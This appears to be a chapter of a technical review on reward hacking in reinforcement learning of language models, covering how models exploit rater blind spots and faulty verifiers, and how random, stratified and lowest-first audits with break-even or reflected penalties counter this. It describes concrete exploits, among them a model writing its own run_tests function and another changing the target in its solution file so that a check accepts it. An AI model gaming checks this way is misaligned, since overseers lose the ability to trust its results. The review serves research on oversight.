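In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers said the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They had not prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They argued that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the story from the reward model because a person with limited time cannot check a long text either.

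This last argument is only partly convincing, because a rater with three minutes can search the story for a suspicious quote, which a reward model without the story cannot do. The critics also pointed out that judges in the earlier study that inspired the design had a tool that verified quotes. They also noted that the paper mentioned neither the shortened stories nor the missing ones.

The critics did not rerun the human study, so its finding that people approved more wrong answers from these trained models still stands. The reading results are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, since the model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it. Under those conditions, arguing more persuasively is almost the only way for the model to get more reward. The repaired run fits the opposite case, in which the model can learn to answer correctly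 and gets more reward for doing so.

The programming result holds up better. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the reward came from running the program, and the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, though they did not retrain the programming model to check.

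### Errors that remain when training rewards correctness

Even an accurate reward can leave errors that are harder to catch. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, using models that answer questions about images. They first had 65 volunteers judge whether statements matched pictures. Five people judged each item, with 20 seconds per judgment. The researchers called an error *obvious* if at least four of the five caught it. It was *elusive* if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds. For one photo of a boat, 80 percent of volunteers rejected the false claim that the sky was clear, but only 20 percent rejected the false claim that the boat was wooden.

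They then trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, a model that takes both images and text, to give correct answers. A program and a model judge compared its answers with references that people had reviewed. Accuracy on questions about obvious errors rose from 53 to 81 percent, and on questions about elusive ones from 33 to 57 percent.

To test the effect on people, the researchers had the original and trained versions of the model write detailed image descriptions, then picked out 100 false sentences from each version. Ten participants, who did not know which version had written a sentence, caught 70 percent of the original model's errors and 60 percent of the trained model's. The paper gives no significance test, and with 100 sentences per version, chance could account for some of the drop. The researchers also prompted the model to make bold guesses about unclear details, which probably made subtle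 errors more common than in normal use.

The detection rate can drop without a reward for hiding errors. Training removed about 58 percent of the model's errors on the obvious questions but only 36 percent on the elusive ones. Suppose a model starts with 50 errors of each kind, and people catch 80 percent of the obvious ones and 30 percent of the elusive ones. After the same reductions, 21 obvious and 32 elusive errors remain. The overall detection rate falls from 55 to 50 percent, although no error has become harder to catch. The number of errors that people miss also falls, from 45 to about 27. A falling detection rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is exploiting its raters, and it can accompany an improvement for users.

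Pang and colleagues also tried to steer training away from elusive errors. Let *a* be the share of volunteers who judged an item correctly. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer earned

$$-k\,(1-a)$$

where *k* rises or falls during training to keep the total penalty near a set budget. If *k* is 1, a wrong answer costs 0.8 when only one volunteer in five judged the item correctly, and nothing when all five did. The researchers left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have canceled these differences within each group.

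With this reward, accuracy on the elusive questions reached 65 percent, and participants caught 77 percent of the errors in the descriptions. In two other models, accuracy on these questions also improved, by 6 to 10 points over training for correctness alone. Information about what people miss can therefore be useful in training. However, the method needs several human judgments of each item, and it penalizes errors based on the question, not on how the answer looks.

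Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found a similar decline with model judges. They compared successive training stages of two models on math and factual questions, and asked three smaller commercial models whether each answer was correct. On grade-school math, one analysis covered wrong answers that the judges had accepted before seeing any reasoning. When shown the reasoning, the judges rejected 72 percent of such answers from an early stage of one model, Tulu3.1-8B, but only 60 percent after that model had been trained on preferences between pairs of answers.

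Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made the reasoning for wrong answers look more convincing. That is plausible, but the models from the two training stages did not make their errors on the same questions. As in the image study, the later model may simply have fixed the earlier model's easiest mistakes.

### How predictable human misses are

A model can learn to exploit raters' mistakes only if the training reward at least partly reflects them. The programming half of the study by Wen and colleagues suggests that even a very simple imitation of raters can meet this condition. A reward based on just two simple tests had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one human's verdicts and another's.

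The two-test reward and human verdicts had a correlation of 0.59, which is too high to arise only from both often being right. They must also have made some of the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, actual correctness would be the only link between them, and their correlation could not exceed 0.49, the correlation between human verdicts and the full test suite.

These shared mistakes must be false passes, because any program that passes the full suite also passes its two simplest tests, so the two-test reward never rejects a correct program. The humans must therefore have been more likely to accept a wrong program if it passed the two tests than if it failed them. Passing two tests is not a surface cue, since someone has to run the program to find out, but running it takes almost no compute.

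The same reasoning applies to the raters. If their mistakes were unrelated, the correlation between two raters would be about 0.49 squared, or 0.24, but it is 0.63. So a second rater with the same habits would miss many of the errors the first one missed, as Casper and colleagues warned.

The evidence that language models share people's blind spots is much weaker. Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition math problems and compared their verdicts with those of the three model judges. When both groups saw the reasoning, their agreement was 0.50 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

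Much of that agreement comes from both sides being right. The students judged 81 percent of the answers correctly and the models 85 percent, and half of the answers were wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, and each side was equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, kappa would still be about 0.43. When they saw only the final answers and the models could reason first, unrelated mistakes would give a kappa of 0.47, and the actual kappa was 0.48. With so few people and problems, these gaps are too small to show that the model judges could predict which errors the students would miss.

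Simple features can also fail to predict misses. Pang and colleagues sorted the claims in their image data into six types by what a person had to check. The mix of types was very similar for obvious and elusive errors, so knowing a claim's type would help little in predicting whether people would catch the error. For text, the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a model can easily change. The study did not test whether these cues predict individual misses.

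A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that directly tests whether a model can predict which errors human raters will catch. To run such a test, researchers would collect wrong answers, record who caught each error, and have a model rank errors it had not seen by how likely people were to miss them. Comparing this ranking with one based only on length, tone and formatting would show how much of the pattern in missed errors depends on surface cues.

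The image data from Pang and colleagues could be a starting point, but five judgments per item are too few for precise labels. If each volunteer has a 60 percent chance of catching an error, four or more of the five will catch it about a third of the time, and two or fewer will catch it about as often. The same error could therefore get either label by chance, and even a perfect predictor would appear to make many mistakes.

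## Random deep audits

Under this design, every answer that the ordinary check accepts has the same probability *a* of also getting a deep audit. This probability does not depend on the answer's length, tone or topic, so a model cannot lower its risk of an audit by changing how its answers look.

Assume for now that the deep check is always right. A wrong answer then escapes only if the ordinary check misses it and no audit follows, so the detection rate becomes

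$$d_a(z) = 1 - (1-a)\,(1-d(z))$$

At an audit rate of 10 percent, rater A's detection rate rises from 80 to 82 percent for plain answers and from 40 to 46 percent for polished ones, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 36. An audit rate of *a* multiplies the gap by 1 − *a*, so halving it would require deep checks of half of all accepted answers.

The audits affect training even less. Polished errors passed three times as often as plain ones before the audits (60 percent against 20), and they still pass three times as often afterwards (54 against 18). In the earlier toy model of training, the polished share of errors would therefore rise just as fast as without audits.

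### The break-even penalty

Audits do much more if a caught error costs the model something. Suppose an answer earns 1 if it passes, 0 if the ordinary check rejects it, and −*L* if an audit finds it wrong. A wrong answer with cue *z* then earns, on average,

$$(1-d(z))\,\bigl[(1-a) - aL\bigr]$$

The factor in front of the bracket is the probability that an error passes the ordinary check. The bracket is the average reward for an error that passes, and it does not contain *z*. If the penalty *L* equals (1 − *a*)/*a*, the bracket is zero, so the average reward for wrong answers is zero whatever they look like. At a 10 percent audit rate, this break-even penalty is 9, because on average nine of every ten errors that pass go unaudited and are rewarded 1 each, and the penalty for the tenth has to cancel those rewards.

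| Audit rate | Rater A's detection rate, plain | Rater A's detection rate, polished | Gap (points) | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 40 | none |
| 1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 39.6 | 99 |
| 5% | 81% | 43% | 38 | 19 |
| 10% | 82% | 46% | 36 | 9 |
| 25% | 85% | 55% | 30 | 3 |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 20 | 1 |

The penalty makes the reward for errors more uniform across surface features. It doesn't make detection much more uniform, but training depends on the reward rather than on the detection pattern itself. The penalty also works for cues nobody has thought of, and it removes the reward for guessing, which remained even with rater B's flat detection pattern.

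If the penalty *L* is too small, some of the incentive to polish errors remains. With *L* = 4 and a 10 percent audit rate, plain errors earn 0.1 on average and polished ones 0.3. If the penalty is too large, the incentive reverses. With *L* = 14, the averages are −0.1 and −0.3. Polished errors do worse because more of them reach the audit.

A low audit rate makes the reward noisy even when its average is correct. At a 10 percent rate, an accepted error gets a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise, for a standard deviation of 3. At a 1 percent rate, with the penalty increased to keep the same average, the standard deviation is about 10. Training can average this noise away, but only over many errors.

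The arithmetic also assumes that training responds to the average reward, which is not quite true of GRPO. Suppose the ordinary check accepts all eight answers in a group and an audit then finds one of them wrong. The caught answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 whether *L* is 9 or 0, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. A developer who wants the break-even penalty to have its intended effect has to drop that division, as Dr. GRPO does, or apply the correction outside the advantage formula.

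### Testing the arithmetic

Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment that comes close to a direct test. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, solved short arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a suggested answer attributed to a classmate, which was correct 30 percent of the time. Half of the ordinary reward came from a learned estimate of whether the model's answer was right, and the other half was a bonus for agreeing with the classmate. The deep check was a program that compared the model's answer with the true result.

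Training on the ordinary reward alone taught the model to copy the classmate's answer almost every time, and its accuracy fell from a peak of 82 percent to 32 percent. Wang then had the program check a random 5 percent of answers and used the results in different ways.

The obvious way is to replace the ordinary reward with the true one whenever the program has checked the answer. This leaves an unchecked copy with its full reward, much like an audit with no extra penalty. The alternative gives each checked answer extra weight to stand in for the ones that nobody checked:

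$$R = \tilde{Y} + \frac{V\,(Y - \tilde{Y})}{a}$$

Here $\tilde{Y}$ is the ordinary reward, *Y* is the true reward, and *V* is 1 if the program checked the answer and 0 if not. For an ordinary pass-fail check, this formula reproduces the break-even penalty. A false pass has $\tilde{Y}$ = 1 and *Y* = 0, so at a 10 percent audit rate its reward when caught is 1 − 10 = −9.

| Training reward | Answers checked | Final accuracy | Answers matching the classmate's |
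|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 0 | 31.8% | 99.7% |
| True reward swapped in | 5% | 32.0% | 99.3% |
| True reward swapped in | 20% | 44.8% | 85.3% |
| Weighted correction | 5% | 96.5% | 32.2% |
| True reward only | 100% | 98.2% | 31.5% |

Replacing the ordinary reward with the true one for one answer in twenty did not help, but weighting the results of the same checks nearly matched full verification, with about 1,260 checks during training instead of 25,600. The learned half of the ordinary reward had required another 4,096 checked answers beforehand, but a variant that ignored the ordinary reward and gave weighted rewards only to checked answers still reached 97.5 percent, though it learned more slowly.

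These are averages over three runs of one small model, which could already solve most of the problems at the start. The exploit was also very common, so even sparse checks found it often. Still, a 5 percent audit either failed completely or worked almost perfectly, depending only on how much weight each result carried.

### Why the ordinary check's record is not enough

Audits are expensive, but a developer cannot, in general, find false passes by studying the training run instead. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that this is true even with a complete record of every prompt, answer, verdict and parameter update.

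The proof compares a situation where every accepted answer is correct with one where some accepted answers are wrong. Both use the same ordinary check, and training uses only its verdicts. With the same random draws, the model therefore gives the same answers, earns the same rewards and makes the same updates in both. The two records are identical, so any alarm based on the record goes off as often when there are no errors as when there are some.

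Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not help a monitor tell which ones. Any division of the accepted answers into correct and wrong fits the record as well as the same division with the labels swapped, so whatever the monitor predicts about a particular answer is false under one of the two labelings. The record alone cannot steer training either, because an update that reduces false passes under one labeling reduces correct answers under the other. The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model has this weakness. In Wang's test, a tenfold increase in that penalty slowed the decline, but accuracy still ended at 80 percent.

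The result limits only what can be guaranteed, so a monitor can still do well in practice. Anyone who knows that a cited study must exist, or that a sorting program must return a sorted list, can rule out many of the labelings that the proof allows. Moya and colleagues make the same point. But that knowledge comes from outside the record, and checking an answer against it is itself a small audit.

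Audits add the missing labels. In the earlier example, false passes rose from 10 to 25 of every 100 answers while correct passes stayed at 40. With 10,000 answers at each stage, auditing 10 percent of the passes would find about 100 errors in 500 audits early in training and about 250 in 650 later. The audits would have revealed that the share of false passes rose from 20 to 38 percent.

Waiting for the problem to correct itself is risky, because false passes can be self-reinforcing. In the simplest case the researchers analyze, a prompt has one correct answer, one false pass and one answer that the check rejects. The false pass's share of accepted answers then grows whenever it is already more common than the correct answer. In simulations with more answers, the outcome also depended on the starting mix. Correctness rose throughout when false passes began as 10 percent of accepted answers,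 rose and then fell when they began as 30 percent, and fell from the start when they began as half.

### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues use audit results to change the direction of training instead of the reward. Ordinary training follows *g*, the direction in which a small change in the model's parameters raises the acceptance rate fastest. Audits make it possible to estimate *h*, the direction that raises the rate of false passes fastest. The simplest correction subtracts some multiple of *h* from each update. But correct and wrong answers depend on the same parameters, so this can make correct answers rarer too.

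*Projected audit correction* first removes from *h* the part that points along *g*:

$$\text{update} = g - \lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\, g\right)$$

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. What remains of *h* is perpendicular to *g*, so for small steps the correction doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Accepted answers are either correct or false passes, so if the correction reduces false passes, it must increase correct answers by the same amount. Suppose an ordinary update would raise acceptance by 1 point, with 0.2 points from correct answers and 0.8 from false passes. If the correction takes 1 point off false passes and adds 1 point to correct answers, acceptance still rises by 1 point, but correct answers now rise by 1.2 points and false passes fall by 0.2.

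The theorem behind the method assumes that the audits cover every false pass the model could produce. It also assumes that the ordinary check never rejects a correct answer, that audits make no mistakes, and that the correction outweighs the pull toward false passes.

Random audits do not strictly satisfy the coverage assumption, since most false passes go unaudited. But if every accepted answer has a known chance *a* of being audited, a developer can still estimate *h* correctly on average by counting each caught error 1/*a* times, or four times at a 25 percent audit rate. This fails for any kind of answer that auditors never look at. In a simulation that used a fixed list of audited answers, false passes stayed common when the list covered only a small share of them.

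The researchers then tried the method on Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a 12-digit answer. The ordinary check compared only the last two digits, and the deep check compared all twelve. Every prompt contained an incorrect hint whose last two digits were right, so copying it produced a false pass on the ordinary check. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that failed both checks. Each reinforcement learning run lasted 20 rounds of 16 answers.

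| Training | Accepted | Correct | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| No audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| A quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| All audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |

All four trained models had an acceptance rate of about 99 percent, so without audits a developer could not have distinguished the model that was almost always right from the one that was almost always wrong. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took an average of 72 deep checks per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The figure for auditing half is slightly lower than for auditing a quarter, but the difference is probably noise, since each figure averages five runs that differed by several points.

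The projection mattered less than the theory might suggest. When all accepted answers were audited, the projected version was 85 percent correct after five rounds, compared with 66 percent for the version that simply subtracted *h*. By the end, the simple version was level or slightly better, with 96.1 percent correct when a quarter of accepted answers were audited. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the audits, and the projection made it happen sooner.

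The method may have succeeded partly because it used the audits so forcefully. Each correction moved the parameters at least as far as the ordinary update did, and corrections could also act when all eight answers to a prompt passed, a case where GRPO provides no learning signal. The task also suited sparse audits. There was one main trick, so each caught copy was informative about nearly all the unaudited ones, and the model had already seen correct solutions to fall back on. If a model had a hundred different ways of getting past the check, 72 audits would have revealed only a few of them.

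### Perfect checks at intervals

Egashira and colleagues tried a variant that audits whole training steps instead of single answers. In their arithmetic experiments, a faulty checker graded most steps and a perfect checker graded the rest. Caught errors carried no extra penalty.

Where the fault had made accuracy level off too early, using a perfect checker at every tenth step mostly solved the problem. The models learned more slowly than with a perfect checker throughout but reached similar accuracy. Where the fault had made the model collapse, using a perfect checker at every tenth step slowed the collapse only slightly, but using one at every second step prevented it.

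GRPO may explain part of the difference. Once a model gets only 2 percent of sums right, about 92 percent of its groups of four answers contain no correct one. Even a perfect checker gives every answer in such a group the same reward, so late audits usually cannot reinforce correct answers. The nine steps with a faulty checker between perfectly checked steps also keep reinforcing the trick, and without a penalty, one perfectly checked step cannot cancel their effect.

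In most of these runs, the models kept the behavior that triggered the fault and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so their answers satisfied both checkers. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, and the models learned only from the steps that used the perfect checker. This is good for accuracy, but it makes the faulty checker less useful than before, because every error the models still make now carries the cue and the faulty checker catches none of them. A developer who ended the perfect checks at that point would have no working oversight.

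### Announced audits and experienced penalties

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested audits in a randomized experiment with 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads. Before construction began, officials in some villages learned that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4 percent. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what each had actually cost. The announcement cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points, which the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* describes as more than enough to make the audits cost-effective. However, almost 20 percent of spending was still missing in villages that were sure to be audited. Most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure and would not have proved theft. Officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their own relatives,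 which suggests that some of the corruption changed form. Unlike these officials, who responded to an announced risk of audit, a model in training responds to penalties it has received.

Random audits can miss a model's rare errors for an entire training run. If a certain kind of error gets past the ordinary check ten times during a run and the audit rate is 10 percent, there is a 35 percent chance that no audit catches it. The model then receives ten full rewards for that error, however large the penalty would have been. The average reward for the error over many runs is still zero, but a developer usually trains the final model only once.

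### Errors in the deep check

The analysis so far has assumed a perfect deep check, which is the design's most serious weakness. With the break-even penalty, an accepted answer's average reward equals the probability that the deep check would accept it. In effect, the deep check determines the average reward, even when an answer contains errors it cannot detect.

Let *m(z)* be the share of false passes with cue *z* that the deep check would also miss. A wrong answer then earns (1 − *d(z)*) *m(z)* on average. If the deep check misses 10 percent of false passes regardless of style, rater A's plain errors earn 0.02 and polished ones 0.06, down from 0.2 and 0.6. But if polish also impresses the deep reviewer, who misses 5 percent of the plain errors and 40 percent of the polished ones, the averages are 0.01 and 0.24. Polished errors would then earn 24 times as much as plain ones, compared with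 three times as much before the audits.

A deep check can have such a hole even when its procedure sounds rigorous. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) worked with access rules, programs that allow or block a request based on ten features such as the user's role and the tool involved. A model had to explain each decision by citing the features behind it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered and score every explanation without error.

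The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on flawed versions of this score. One version was based on whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, a standard measure in research on explanations. An explanation that cites nearly everything passes that test. After 150 steps, the flawed score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite unnecessary features, in one case citing eight when three had settled the decision. Two runs trained on the exact score averaged 0.871.

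For the same amount of error in ranking explanations, checks that gave explanations too much credit did about 2.3 times as much harm as checks that gave too little, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 7.3. When the researchers repeated the work with different software and other models, they found the same direction of effect but not the same size. The flawed measure of sufficiency caused a loss of 0.218 points in the original experiment and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten later runs. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend strictness when a check has to err one way or the other. This fits the finding by Egashira and colleagues that false passes do lasting damage, while false rejections mostly cause delay.

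They also show how to look for such holes before training. They gave each check pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it rated the worse one higher. The measure of sufficiency did so 21 percent of the time, and a check that looked only at the final decision did so 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. A language model judge did so only 9 percent of the time, and in the single run that used it for training, the trained model did about as well as with the exact score. Developers can test a deep check the same way with planted errors, although they will only find the holes they think to test for.

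Deep checks in everyday use are far from exact. Full test suites are the standard deep check for code, but Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rajan which found that the tests for 28.5 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems, accept at least one incorrect solution. An audit that reran those tests would pass the same wrong programs every time. Human review isn't a safe standard either, since people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in the study of model-written summaries. Olken's auditors found mostly paperwork problems in the same projects where engineers using core samples found money missing.

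Deep checks also fail some correct answers, and the break-even penalty makes each wrongful failure a large loss. If a reviewer wrongly fails 10 percent of correct answers and the audit rate is 10 percent, an accepted correct answer earns 0.9 on average but occasionally receives −9. A second review of every failed answer would help. If the two reviewers made mistakes independently, and an answer were penalized only when both failed it, wrongful failures would drop from 10 percent to 1 percent. However, the share of errors that escape the audit would rise from 10 percent to 19 percent, and missed errors are more dangerous than wrongful failures. Two experts with the same training would probably also share some blind spots, so the gain would be smaller than these figures suggest.

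### The cost of deep checks

Wang's 5 percent audit needed about 1,260 checks and Moya and colleagues' 25 percent audit needed 72, but programs did both at almost no cost. Human audits of a large run would take far more work. If the ordinary check accepts half of the 9.2 million answers from one pass through the *DeepSeekMath* questions, auditing 10 percent of the accepted answers would take 460,000 deep checks. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take 115,000 hours, or a year's work for 58 people.

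The checks would cost 4.6 million dollars in total at ten dollars each. Lambert gives prices in that range for ordinary human comparisons, so an expert who opens every source would probably cost much more.

A large run can use a lower audit rate, because the noise in the average reward depends mainly on how many false passes the audits catch. Audits catch about 100 errors whether they sample 1,000 false passes at 10 percent or 10,000 at 1 percent, and the standard error of the average reward is about 0.1 in both cases. At 1 percent, the human audit above shrinks to 11,500 hours, or about a year's work for six people. But the break-even penalty grows to 99, and an error that passes the ordinary check 100 times has a 37 percent chance of never being audited.

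## Which answers to audit and how to penalize a caught error

A single audit rate doesn't use what a developer already knows about where the ordinary check fails. With *stratified spot-checks*, the developer sorts accepted answers into strata, such as subject areas or difficulty levels, and sets a separate audit rate for each, perhaps 2 percent for simple arithmetic and 30 percent for drug interactions.

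Suppose the ordinary check has accepted 1,000 answers, 900 to easy questions and 100 to hard ones. Of the easy answers, 45 (5 percent) are wrong, and of the hard answers, 40 (40 percent) are wrong, for an overall error rate of 8.5 percent. The developer can pay for 100 deep checks, which all cost the same. How to divide them between easy and hard answers depends on what the checks are for.

### Estimating errors, catching them and changing the reward

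To estimate the overall error rate, the developer should sample each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results, a rule that statisticians call Neyman allocation:

$$n_s \propto N_s\sqrt{p_s(1-p_s)}$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of accepted answers in stratum *s*, and $p_s$ is the share of them that are false passes. The formula gives 196 for the easy answers and 49 for the hard ones, so about 80 of the 100 checks should go to easy answers and 20 to hard ones. There are so many easy answers that a small mistake in estimating their error rate distorts the total more than a larger mistake in estimating the rate for hard answers.

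The developer would catch the most errors by using every check on hard answers. Auditing a hard answer finds an error 40 percent of the time and auditing an easy one 5 percent of the time, so the two would be equally good value only if the hard audit cost eight times as much.

| Easy audits | Hard audits | Errors caught on average | Standard error of the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 8.5 | 2.6 points |
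| 80 | 20 | 12 | 2.5 points |
| 50 | 50 | 22.5 | 2.9 points |
| 0 | 100 | 40 | no estimate for easy answers |

If the aim is to change what training rewards, the penalty has to vary with the audit rate. With 50 audits in each stratum, the audit rate is 5.6 percent for easy answers and 50 percent for hard ones, and the break-even penalties from the previous section are 17 and 1. If a developer used a penalty of 1 for both, hard errors that passed the ordinary check would earn nothing on average, but easy ones would still earn 0.89. With the break-even penalty in each stratum, the average reward for these errors is zero however the developer divides the audits, and the division affects only the noise. With 50 audits in each stratum, the reward has a standard deviation of 4.1 for easy errors and 1 for hard ones.

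Uneven audits also distort simple averages. In the 50–50 split, 22.5 percent of audited answers are wrong, although the true rate is 8.5 percent. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by weighting each audited answer by one divided by its chance of being audited. Each audited easy error counts as 18 errors and each audited hard one as 2, which gives 45 + 40 = 85 errors in 1,000 answers, the correct number. Wang's weighted reward correction applied the same idea to training.

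Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that more data does not remove the distortion. If a company audits mainly the cases where a model judge's confidence appears low, and then averages the audited results as if they were typical, the average can converge to the wrong value even with unlimited audits.

### Random human audits as a measuring tool

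Random audits are better supported as a way to measure errors than as a way to train models. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, consider a common shortcut for comparing AI agents, in which an evaluator measures a model judge's error rates once, on an expert-labeled sample, and uses those rates to correct every agent's score. The shortcut fails if the judge's errors depend on what it reads. In earlier data they cite, three judges recognized 84 to 88 percent of successful runs when the runs were short, but only 18 to 48 percent when they were long. Even if length is not the cause, an agent that tends to produce long runs would get an unfairly low score.

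The alternative is to make a cheap prediction for every case and correct it with randomly chosen human labels:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{m}_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat{m}_i)\right]$$

Here $\hat{m}_i$ is the predicted chance that case *i* is a success, $Y_i$ is the human verdict, $R_i$ is 1 if a human checked the case and 0 if not, and $\varphi_i$ is the probability that a human checks it. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as the audits are random with known probabilities, the human labels are correct, and no prediction uses its own case's label.

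In a simulation with four agents, the shortcut never recovered the true ranking in 250 attempts, and its average error for one agent was 24.5 percentage points. With random audits, every agent's average error was below 0.3 points. In another simulation, which sorted cases into 48 types, auditing 12 percent of cases gave a typical error of about 2 points. Estimating the judge's accuracy separately for each type gave an error of 7.7 points, even with 4,800 labels.

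Choosing the best audit rates added little here, since a uniform rate produced only about 8 percent more variance than the ideal allocation. The ideal allocation also depends on error rates that the evaluator has to estimate from a pilot round. With 20,000 cases, the allocation based on those estimates was no better than a uniform one, and it came within 2 percent of the ideal only with 500,000.

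Stopping early is a bigger danger. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval after every case, the interval contained the true value every time in only 54 percent of runs. Wider intervals designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5 percent of runs. All of these results come from simulated or partly simulated data, and nobody trained a model on the audits.

### Auditing the hardest prompts first

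*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of stratified auditing in training. Programs did both the ordinary and the deep checks. The researchers stratified prompts by difficulty, which they measured during training by counting how many of a prompt's sampled answers passed the ordinary check.

The number of passing answers matters because GRPO compares each answer with the others for the same prompt. With 16 answers per prompt and the version of the formula that Li and colleagues used, a lone passing answer gets an advantage of 3.75. If four answers pass, each gets 1.68. If twelve pass, each gets 0.56, and if all sixteen pass, each gets zero. A deep check that catches a lone false pass therefore removes an advantage almost seven times as large as one that catches a false pass among twelve passing answers.

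Their rule, which I will call lowest-first auditing, starts with the prompt in each batch that has the fewest passing answers and audits every one of those answers. It then moves to the prompt with the next fewest, and continues until it has used its budget, a fixed share of all passing answers in the batch.

One of the two environments used LeetCode programming problems. The ordinary check ran a function called "run_tests", but a model could write its own function with that name, which the check would run instead. A false pass was a program that passed only its own tests. The deep check ran the problem's real test suite, with a budget of 33 percent of passing answers. The model was Qwen3-4B.

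In the other environment, Countdown-Code, the model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It could cheat by changing the target in its own solution file to match its expression's value. The deep check compared the expression with the original numbers and target. The model was Qwen2.5-3B, and the budget was 28 percent. In both environments, training started from a model that already produced false passes about a quarter of the time and ran for 40 steps.

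An accepted LeetCode program earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure earned 0.5. The table shows the share of all answers that were false passes in the last ten steps.

| Answers audited (LeetCode) | Reward for a caught false pass | False passes at the end | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% | 1 |
| Random third of passing answers | −2.5 | 46–56% | 3 |
| Prompts in random order, up to a third | −2.5 | 36–52% | 3 |
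| Lowest-first, up to a third | −2.5 | 0–0.2% | 3 |
| Eight random prompts per step | 0.5 | 42% | 1 |
| Eight lowest prompts per step | 0.5 | 46% | 1 |
| Eight lowest prompts per step | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1 |
| All passing answers | 0.5 | 1–21% | 3 |
| All passing answers | −2.5 | 0% | 3 |

Lowest-first auditing nearly eliminated false passes within about ten steps, while random audits with the same penalty and budget rule did little or nothing. It also needed about half as many deep checks, because the budget was a share of passing answers and fewer answers passed once false passes became rare. In Countdown-Code, the final share of false passes was 0.08 percent with lowest-first auditing and 50 percent with prompts in random order, though the random version had only one run.

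Catching more errors per check explains only part of this. In the first five LeetCode steps, 55 to 63 percent of lowest-first audits found a false pass, compared with 44 to 46 percent of random-order audits. That advantage is modest compared with the large difference in outcome, so it probably mattered more that lowest-first audits caught the errors that training was encouraging most.

The effect carried over to 119 held-out LeetCode problems. Models trained with random-order audits gave false passes on 49 to 62 percent of answers, compared with at most 0.3 percent for models trained with lowest-first audits. Both solved about the same share of problems correctly. The models trained with random-order audits had learned to write their own tests almost everywhere, including in programs that were correct anyway. On another set of held-out problems, they wrote their own tests in 99 percent of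 answers to the easiest third and 94 percent of answers to the hardest third, but false passes rose from 2 percent of answers to 32 percent because their programs for the hard problems were more often wrong.

### The reflected penalty

The reward of −2.5 is what Li and colleagues call the *reflected* penalty. It lies as far below the reward for an ordinary failure as the reward for passing lies above it. If an accepted answer earns *r*<sub>pass</sub> and an ordinary failure earns *r*<sub>fail</sub>, a caught false pass earns

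$$2\,r_{\text{fail}} - r_{\text{pass}}$$

For LeetCode this is 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5, and for Countdown-Code it is 2 × 0.2 − 1.2 = −0.8.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are false passes and the other 12 are ordinary failures. Without an audit, each false pass has an advantage of +1.68. If an audit catches all four and gives them the reward for failure, all 16 answers have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. The reflected penalty instead turns +1.68 into −1.68, so training discourages the trick as strongly as it would have encouraged it without the audit.

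This is why the choice of prompts made no difference when caught answers earned 0.5. The audits stopped the trick from earning anything on some prompts, but it still earned rewards on all the others. Even auditing every passing answer did not reliably eliminate false passes at that reward. Correct programs that also defined their own tests still passed the audit, which probably helped the habit persist.

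*Steering RL Training*, the earlier study that built the LeetCode environment, got better results with a similar reward. A monitor examined every answer, and flagged answers lost their reward for passing. With a perfectly accurate monitor, the trained models almost never produced false passes. Those runs started from a model that hardly ever used the trick, whereas the runs by Li and colleagues started after it had become common. Taking away the reward may be enough to keep a model from learning the trick, but not to make it stop once the trick is common.

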